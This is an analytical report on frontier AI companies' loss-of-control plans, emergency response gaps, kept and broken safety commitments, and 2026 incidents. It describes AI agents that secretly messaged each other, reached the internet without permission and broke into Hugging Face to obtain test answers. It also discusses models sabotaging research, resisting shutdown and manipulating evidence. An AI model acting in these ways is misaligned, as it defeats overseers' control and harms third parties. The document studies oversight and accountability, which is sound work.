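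Anthropic has already postponed one goal, moving the first phase of two experimental security projects from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more urgent improvements. It has also become sceptical that isolated computer networks will be feasible within one to two years. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic published the delay and its reasons, which gives readers more information than companies that set no dates provide.

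Anthropic also warns in the policy that once AI does much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, including Anthropic's own, the company has to consider that AI may have manipulated the evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof in that situation but doesn't specify a test that could meet them.

### The other companies

Meta's April 2026 framework update describes two scenarios in which important controls fail. It also lists wider concerns, such as models copying themselves or people losing the skills to supervise AI, but makes no binding commitment to assess or reduce them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the same update replaced "Stop" at Meta's highest risk level with "Develop with Mitigations". Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy but hasn't published one. The institute found some early work at xAI but no sign of a follow-up, and it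 found no public strategy at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

### Coverage by failure mode

The next table shows what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published on six ways of losing control of advanced AI. Where the table doesn't mention a company, the documents discussed above contain nothing specific from that company on that way of losing control.

| Failure | Threshold | Named safeguard | Stop rule |
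|---|---|---|---|
| A model secretly sabotages its developer's work | Anthropic: described in words. OpenAI: exploratory tiers. Google DeepMind: early-warning level for stealth | Monitoring at all three | None specific to this failure |
| AI research outpaces human oversight | Anthropic: AI progress doubles in speed, or AI can replace all its researchers. OpenAI: a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time. Google DeepMind: described in words | Anthropic: central records searched by AI. OpenAI: not yet specified for the Critical level | OpenAI: halt development at Critical without safeguards. Anthropic: delay, depending on competitors |
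| A model breaks out of its test environment | OpenAI: High and Critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI: isolated computers and monitoring | OpenAI: pause the activity if staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes |
| A model resists shutdown | Google DeepMind and OpenAI: named as a risk, with no separate threshold | Meta: a published description of intended behaviour, including accepting shutdown | None |
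| People gradually lose the ability to supervise AI | None. Meta lists the concern | None | None |
| Insiders use AI to seize power | Anthropic: same as for automated research | Anthropic: records searched for suspicious behaviour by staff. Limits on the chief executive are only a recommendation to the industry | None specific to this failure |

The row on models breaking out is the most complete, though OpenAI filled it in largely after its own agents had broken out. The stop rule in that row pauses only one activity, not the whole programme. The row on the slow loss of human supervision is the emptiest, perhaps because no single event would trigger a response. A company could still measure this loss, for example by testing every year whether its engineers can find faults in AI-written code without help from AI.

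### Objections to the grades

The grades may partly reflect the reviewers' own worries about advanced AI. One reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" when the Future of Life Institute released the index. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a few harsh reviewers lowered the average. A more sympathetic panel might well have given Anthropic a C for the same evidence, but it would still have found no published stop rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate his own company's problems, also says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

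The index also relies mainly on public documents, and companies may have better plans than they publish. For example, Anthropic gives its staff and board a fuller version of its roadmap. The evidence stops in June 2026, before OpenAI introduced its new monitoring rules. So the grades can't show that a company has no plan. But outsiders can't hold a company to a plan they haven't seen. OpenAI has also admitted that it doesn't know how to reach its goal safely, which makes it unlikely that a complete solution exists in private.

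Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in secret what is safe for everyone else. This is a serious answer to the worry about concentrated power but a weak one on loss of control, because a developer can't monitor, correct or shut down copies of a model that other people are running. A company that releases models this way therefore has a greater need for a rule about when not to release one.

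When Davies asked for comment in December 2025, OpenAI pointed to its research, safeguards and testing, and Google DeepMind pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework. Neither mentioned a strategy for AI that exceeds human abilities. A better defence would be that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so any company can honestly offer only a research programme.

This defence works against the strictest demands. Stuart Russell, another of the reviewers, wants proof that the annual risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, and says that companies admit to risks as high as one in three (Cumming). The companies' figures may not be annual, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. But no company could prove Russell's number by testing alone, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Nuclear engineers instead estimate risk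 by combining the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but AI developers have no such data.

The defence that research is unfinished doesn't explain why the rest of the plan is missing. A company can set a maximum acceptable level of risk before it knows how to stay below it, but the Future of Life Institute found no such number published by any of the nine companies. A company can also decide in advance which results would make it stop and who would make that decision. If anything, a company still looking for a method of control needs a rule for when to stop more than a company that has found one, because the research may not finish in time.

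Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral can fairly be said to have published no plan for losing control of advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described some of the dangers in detail and built real safeguards against a few of them, but their plans are inadequate because none of them has said what it would do if its models became too capable to monitor before it finished its research. One of the institute's reviewers called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

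## What happens if prevention fails: emergency response plans

A rule for when to stop makes a company less likely to lose control of a model. It is much less useful once control is lost, when people need to know who will do what in the next few hours.

An emergency response has roughly five stages. Someone has to detect the problem and escalate it to a person with the authority to act. That person has to contain the damage, for example by cutting off access to the model, and notify others who may be in danger. Recovery then involves restoring services that people depend on, fixing the cause and deciding whether to use the model again.

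Safety frameworks and AI laws deal mainly with preventing a catastrophe. The table shows what they offer at each stage of responding to one. It draws partly on gaps identified in the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025).

| Stage | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers test models and monitor their use | Much independent checking, or a view of harm outside the developer's own systems |
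| Escalation | Thresholds that trigger extra safeguards inside a company | An agreed point at which an incident becomes a public emergency |
| Containment | Developers can restrict models that run on their own computers | A tested way to involve cloud providers, other developers and governments |
| Notification | Legal deadlines for telling the authorities in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 | Clear duties for the authority that receives the report |
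| Recovery | General disaster planning, and non-binding guidelines in China | A rule for who decides that a model is safe to switch back on |

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident are often better suited to learning from it than to containing it. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A hospital that had lost its computers would need help long before then. The laws also assume that the government can work out what happened and stop it, but they don't specify how, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

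### Why prevention isn't enough

Suppose that each of five developers has a 99% chance of avoiding a serious failure in any one year, and that failures are independent. The probability that all five avoid one for five years is 0.99^25, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of at least one serious failure. The 99% figure is illustrative, because nobody knows the true figure for any developer.

The developers may also share weaknesses, since they use similar methods. If they always failed together, the chance of a failure over the five years would be only about 5%, but responders would face five failures at once.

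If failures are independent, the developers could also get down to 5% if each cut its yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%. That could be very hard if they have already fixed the easy problems. A response plan that halves the damage from each failure reduces expected damage as much as halving the number of failures would, and it might be cheaper. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for resilience, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life.

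This reasoning doesn't apply to the worst outcomes, since nobody can recover from human extinction. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) accepts that prevention remains the better investment against existential risk. But most current effort already goes into prevention, so Mengesha thinks some additional funding would do more good if spent on response.

### Why companies underinvest in response

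Mengesha's explanation is mostly about incentives. A company pays for its own emergency preparations, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a response team costs a developer $20 million a year and reduces the expected annual damage from its models by $100 million. If only $10 million of that damage would have fallen on the developer, it loses $10 million a year by funding the team, even though society as a whole gains $80 million.

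Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A written trigger for emergency action limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. It is also easy to set badly. If it is too sensitive, false alarms make people stop taking it seriously, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the damage spreads before anyone acts. Someone also has to collect the data the trigger depends on for years, probably without any emergency to justify the expense.

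The argument is stronger for some preparations than for others. OpenAI's spending on monitoring suggests that companies will pay to detect problems in their own systems, at least after an embarrassing failure. They have much less reason to rehearse emergency responses with power companies or prepare warnings for hospitals.

The clauses about competitors in some safety frameworks don't help much either. Mengesha points out that they relax a company's commitments rather than improve its response to the danger.

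### What other industries do

Mengesha compares AI with three fields where organisations have agreed in advance how to work together in an emergency.

The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so people in different countries don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. AI has no agreed equivalent, although the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes graded warning levels. At level 5, the highest, the means of controlling an AI system have fundamentally failed and attempts to correct it don't work.

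The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain health threats within a fixed time. A single case of smallpox triggers this requirement. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call for similar automatic triggers for AI, including when a developer loses control of a model. Most of the triggers in California and EU law apply only after harm is confirmed, when it may be too late to prevent the worst of it.

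The US government names a lead agency for each critical infrastructure sector. That agency brings together the sector's owners and operators through permanent channels, so they already know whom to call when something goes wrong.

These systems have failed too. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should develop capabilities that are useful in many scenarios rather than a detailed response to the most likely one.

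AI emergencies may also be harder to recognise than a reactor accident or an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. Five cases qualified, two qualified only for a lower-level alert, and three qualified for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They worked less well for harm that builds up slowly across many users, because no single event stands out.

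For slow harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which tolerate a normal level of fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed it. The same approach might work for the gradual loss of people's ability to supervise AI, but someone would first have to decide how to measure that loss. Companies have published no threshold for this danger.

### A registry of emergency plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, such as a model escaping from its developer or a cyberattack that disrupts a biology laboratory. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

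Comparing the plans is the best part of the idea because it can reveal conflicts before an attack. Suppose a developer's plan relies on a cloud provider cutting off a model within 15 minutes, while the cloud provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan could be honest and sensible on its own, but together they would fail.

Companies that disagree about how likely a disaster is can also use the registry to tell each other what they would do if one happened. Mengesha cites experiments in which people stopped cooperating to prevent a climate disaster when they didn't know how much cooperation was needed. Knowing what others will do removes some uncertainty, though not uncertainty about the danger itself.

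Companies wouldn't necessarily file honest plans. They already write "may" instead of "will" in safety frameworks, and they would have reason to hedge in emergency plans too, since lawyers could use those plans against them after a disaster. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing resources. This could backfire, because a company might simply hire people who are good at writing plans.

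Mengesha also suggests that companies put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The bond would have to be large. If withdrawing a popular model for a week would cost $300 million, a company with a $100 million bond would save $200 million by breaking its promise. If the authority detected only half of all broken promises, the bond would have to exceed $600 million to deter a company that cared only about money.

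Drills are probably a better test of honesty. A company that claims it can cut off all access to a model within an hour can demonstrate this at a quiet time. Drills can also expose a plan that doesn't work even though the people who wrote it believe in it. Mengesha includes regular exercises in even the simplest version of the registry, and they should be the last thing anyone cuts to save money.

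The plans could be secret and still useful, because their main purpose is to help the responders work together. The cloud provider has to know what the developer expects of it, but the public doesn't. Mengesha would publish the scenarios more widely and restrict the plans to the organisations involved and the coordinating authority. Restricting access seems right for details that would help an attacker.

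Secrecy makes the registry much weaker as a form of public accountability. The authority could reduce this problem, without helping attackers much, by publishing who has filed a plan, who is in charge of each kind of emergency, when the last drill took place and whether it succeeded.

Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in other ways. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, companies might gain too much influence over it, and everyone might feel safer than they should because a plan exists. But a registry can start small, without waiting for an international agreement. A few willing companies in one country could learn a good deal from comparing their plans.

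### Plans for losing control of AI

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on signs to look for. Under their proposal, developers would write escalation procedures, train staff to use them and prepare containment measures that work quickly. Governments would consider mandatory reporting and create safe channels for developers' employees to raise concerns.

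Part of the difficulty is that "loss of control" covers very different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide it into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but not impossible.
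- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Emergency plans matter most in bounded cases, which are also the cases researchers describe most often. Distinguishing these from other cases should help officials avoid treating every misbehaving chatbot as a national crisis.

In the playbook, Stix and colleagues also argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They expect competition to push companies and governments to give AI more access, and they expect a system to malfunction sooner or later. They therefore call for emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to carry out.

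Whether a disaster is bound to happen "sooner or later" depends on how the risk changes. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the risk, but they expect it to keep changing as people give AI new abilities and new uses, so they see little reason to count on a steady decline. Their case for having a plan is convincing even if a disaster is far from inevitable.

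*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases where an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. For deliberate resistance, it proposes increasingly drastic measures, with more senior officials authorising each step. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the danger was over.

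The least drastic level of response would affect at most one facility. The next level would restrict wider infrastructure, such as data centres and networks, and the last would shut down critical infrastructure, including power. Such a shutdown could endanger billions of people by interrupting medical care and supplies of food and water. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that governments use each level only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause.

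This rule needs to account for false alarms. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an alarm is real, and that a shutdown would prevent all the damage if it is. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile only if it does less than a tenth as much harm as the incident would. If backup power and stocks of food and medicine reduced the harm from a shutdown to less than a hundredth of the harm from the incident, officials could justify acting on a 1% chance.

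This is a good argument for spending money on resilience now, since the preparations would help in other disasters too and don't depend on solving alignment. But the paper doesn't explain how officials would detect and verify a loss of control, which is where the 10% would have to come from. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this and the lack of a plan for coordinating countries. The missing coordination plan is a serious gap because AI systems can run in several countries at once.

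### What governments would need to be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues tried to list the abilities a government would need in an AI emergency, such as bringing the right institutions together, acting jointly with other countries and verifying what had happened. They have rated only 13 of the 65 abilities so far, with at most two ratings for each. They judged that 12 of the 13 generally need advance preparation. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency, but were less ready for a loss of control or a seizure of power.

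In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute. If each of the 12 had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 54%. The exact results deserve little weight, as the researchers acknowledge, because they rated the abilities themselves. Even so, a government can be good at most of the necessary tasks and still fail because it does one badly.

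Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments start with cheap steps, such as naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that it already has working relationships with AI developers, cloud providers and allies. At the international level, Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, which wouldn't require a new treaty.

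### Emergency planning in China

China has done more than most countries to include AI in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and cover preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

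The guidelines aren't binding. Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI rules so far mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They recommend that the government require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks. These requirements would strengthen the preparation and early-warning stages but do much less for response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in preventing catastrophes than in responding to them.

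Chinese regulators acted quickly in early 2026 when an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular, restricting its use in government agencies and state-owned companies over data security concerns. However, containing a program that resists control would be much harder than telling state employees to stop using one.

### Has anyone published or rehearsed a plan?

No frontier developer appears to have published a plan that covers all five stages of responding to a loss of control. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts comes closest. It covers detection, escalation and the start of containment inside the company, but not warning outsiders or helping them recover.

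Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, as Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The catastrophe they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which retells the Axios story. Preparing for public anger is reasonable, and some companies may also practise containment in private. But a company won't learn from rehearsing the political reaction whether it could help a bank get its systems working again.

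A minister said in February 2026 that the British government includes loss of control in an AI risk register kept by its technology department (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the government's National Risk Register treats AI as a long-term, chronic risk rather than a possible sudden emergency. When a member of Parliament asked in March how departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control, another minister described research projects and named no coordinating mechanism (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* recounts that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had warned in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis.

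Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US federal government to prepare for AI emergencies, including a loss of control. RAND has since run exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior national security officials responding to an AI crisis. The exercises are useful practice, but RAND is a research organisation, so they can't show whether the real agencies would be ready.

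In November 2026, California and members of Congress proposed three measures that would allow emergency shutdowns of AI systems. None has become law, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises them for leaving the triggers undefined. Officials could therefore gain the power to shut down a dangerous system before anyone has decided what evidence would justify a shutdown.

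## Whether companies kept their promises when releasing models

Promises about releasing a model are easier to check than emergency plans, which remain untested until there is an emergency or at least a drill. A release has a date and usually comes with documents. The method is to take a dated public promise, decide what would count as keeping it, and look for evidence of what the company did.

Checking promises against the public record works best for promises to publish something. If a company promised a safety report with every major model and released one without a report, it broke the promise. Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. For example, OpenAI promised in April 2025 to "review and potentially update" its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. The framework hadn't changed by June 2026, but OpenAI could have reviewed it on time and decided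 not to update it. A company can also describe a safeguard publicly but not use it, and the public record would then wrongly suggest that it kept its promise.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of whether companies kept their promises. It scored all 16 companies that signed up to the eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, when Apple became the last to join. Its method is similar to that of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of the researchers also work on.

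They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for instance, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers scored separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

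The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven got zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34% and eight companies at zero. The low scores for rewards are more revealing, because a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, but a reward only works if outsiders know about it.

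The 53% average is not the share of promises that companies kept, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. OpenAI missed five indicators. Two of them, on reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, belong to that commitment and look like broken promises by the study's criteria. A third indicator covered the insider-threat programme, which OpenAI never promised to describe in public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions "Insider-Risk programs", which may have existed at the time of the study or started later.

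The scoring was also uneven. A company that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking them, but one that largely used other developers' models could get zero for protecting weights. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues accept that the commitments were often worded too vaguely to score well, and question whether such broad ones mean much. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company had kept them, and that companies report their progress, for example after six months.

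### The Seoul commitments

The promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework was easier to check because it had a deadline of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, released a tracker that month and found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of Meta and xAI, but this count covers only whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project also checked whether companies had done everything the commitments describe. A company whose framework lacks clear thresholds would be included in METR's count but could fail the Midas Project's check. That check involves more judgement, and the Midas Project is an advocacy group, so its verdict on a company that published something is more open to dispute than its verdict on one that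 published nothing.

### Late and missing system cards

Three releases in 2025 drew complaints about missing safety documents.

| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later |

Google said its March release was experimental. The company had promised the White House to publish safety reports on significant new models, but the promise set no deadline, so Google can argue that it kept its word. That defence is weak because people were already using the model when the report came out three weeks later, so the report couldn't help them decide whether to start.

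OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Whether this is a good answer depends on what "current" means in the White House text that OpenAI signed, which covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, GPT-4.1 was covered and OpenAI owed the public a report. If the frontier moves as models improve, GPT-4.1 probably wasn't covered, because OpenAI already had more capable models. OpenAI has similar discretion under its own framework, in which it promises to publish results for "major deployments" but decides which deployments are major.

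xAI never signed the White House commitments, so it didn't break them. It did sign at Seoul, where companies promised to be open about how they were carrying out their safety commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information. xAI called Grok 4 the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly have used OpenAI's excuse. But the Seoul text doesn't require a system card on the day of release either. All three companies disappointed people who expected a safety document at launch, but it is hard to prove that any of them broke a written promise.

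### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about safeguards rather than documentation. OpenAI published the system card for this coding model on 5 February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

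Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

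OpenAI had several safeguards against misuse by customers, including automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. The complaint was about safeguards in case the model itself deceived its developers, sabotaged their research or hid what it could do.

### Two readings of one clause

The disputed text is in a table that lists the risks and the safeguards OpenAI requires for each threshold. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI lists two risks. The first is that attackers could automate and scale up their work. The second is that a model could bypass OpenAI's controls, which would weaken the company's ability to manage every other risk. The description of the second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A model with long-range autonomy can carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack.

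The safeguards column then requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project read this to mean that any model rated High for cybersecurity needs the protections before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI says the protections are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

Two things in the framework favour the Midas Project's reading. First, OpenAI wrote explicit conditions into the safeguards column for other requirements. For example, it requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. Second, a separate table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category. The cybersecurity clause would add little to that rule if it also applied only to autonomous models.

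OpenAI's best argument is that it would make sense for each safeguard to apply only when the risk it addresses is present. The cybersecurity row lists two risks, and only the second, which depends on autonomy, involves a misaligned model. The biological weapons row lists no risk from misalignment and requires no protections against it.

The first reading fits the text better, although OpenAI's is a believable account of what the framework was meant to say. Ailabwatch had already read the clause the Midas Project's way in April 2025, taking it to mean that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to trigger the protections. But it added "probably", so the wording wasn't perfectly clear even to a careful reader with no model to defend.

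The timing makes OpenAI's position look worse. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card predicted in November 2025 that models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future", so OpenAI had more than two months to clarify the clause. Instead, it wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and promised to fix it in a later version. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and makes a recommendation, and a note published with the first affected model is a poor substitute for that process. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

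### Whether the model was autonomous

The choice between the readings matters less than the argument about it suggests, because even on the stricter one, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model could not act autonomously. The framework's appendix accepts this as an argument that a model is safe from misalignment. The main difference is the burden of proof. The stricter reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy, while OpenAI's own reading requires the protections only if the model has it.

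OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in its tests, and that internal experts agreed. But the tests were only proxies, and OpenAI concedes in the system card that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy.

The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage cyberattacks, and in other tests it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. But it completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new discoveries after tens of hours of work.

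The definitions also overlap. A model can count as High by automating a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target, which OpenAI said it couldn't rule out. A model that could do this would be close to having long-range autonomy, though OpenAI's definition of autonomy also includes tricking people when the attack requires it.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no good evidence of any. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the protections even on its own reading.

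OpenAI doesn't seem to have had the safeguards its framework required. It monitored its staff's use of Codex through its standard tools, but only after the model had acted. It admitted that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for the safeguards report that a model with these risks would need. OpenAI therefore probably broke its framework as written, and it failed to show that it had complied with the framework as it interpreted it.

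GPT-5.3-Codex was not necessarily very dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model was rarely misaligned, and Apollo Research, which tested it before release, found little covert deception. But Apollo also found that it was better at sabotage than earlier models. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was based mainly on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments of that kind.

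Most of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own system card. If it had published less about its monitoring and tests, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. When checks rely on companies' own disclosures, the companies with the fewest documented problems don't necessarily behave the best.

### The argument returns after the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reportedly acted on their own for days, so the condition OpenAI had relied on in February now seemed to be met. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). By then, OpenAI had been monitoring some, but not all, internal use for almost a year.

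The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have stopped development, as its framework requires when a model has Critical cyber capabilities and suitable safeguards aren't ready. A model can qualify as Critical in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

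An attack on one company doesn't establish that the models met the first criterion. Johnston pointed out that the flaws may not have been severe enough, for instance if none of them gave deep control over a computer's operating system. The attack fits the second criterion better, because the models were trying to get the answers to a test and found their own way to them. But the framework doesn't define how new a strategy or how well defended a target has to be.

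OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in a later model, Astra, it was still preparing a new version of the framework, eWeek reported. The 2025 version had said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. That was a forecast rather than a promise, but the company came close to having a Critical model before deciding what safeguards one would need.

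### What California has done

When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no public decision on that complaint.

The state has instead acted on the July attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls OpenAI a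 public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

SB 53 may not have helped California much. Politico reported that the July attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to cover such conduct.

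The lawsuit could still help clarify the February dispute, because it also concerns safeguards on models inside the company. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents, they might show how its staff understood the clause before anyone complained, which the public record can't show.

A similar complaint would be harder to make about a model released today. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which is now its official framework under the California law. The new framework describes the middle tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the old High threshold, but attaches no specific safeguards to that tier. The Preparedness Framework, including the disputed clause, remains in use, but a watchdog would first have to show that the law still requires OpenAI to follow it.

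## Incidents and unreleased models in 2026

A developer decides what goes into its system cards but has much less control over what the public learns when one of its models breaks into someone else's computers. The victim may go public, staff may talk to reporters, and researchers may find traces online. This happened several times in 2026, so what the companies disclosed can be compared with what other sources revealed.

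### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

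| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents on OpenAI's network | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Staff see an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilds before restarting its tests | OpenAI's security team, but not the full story |
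| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent system attacked it | The public |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI |
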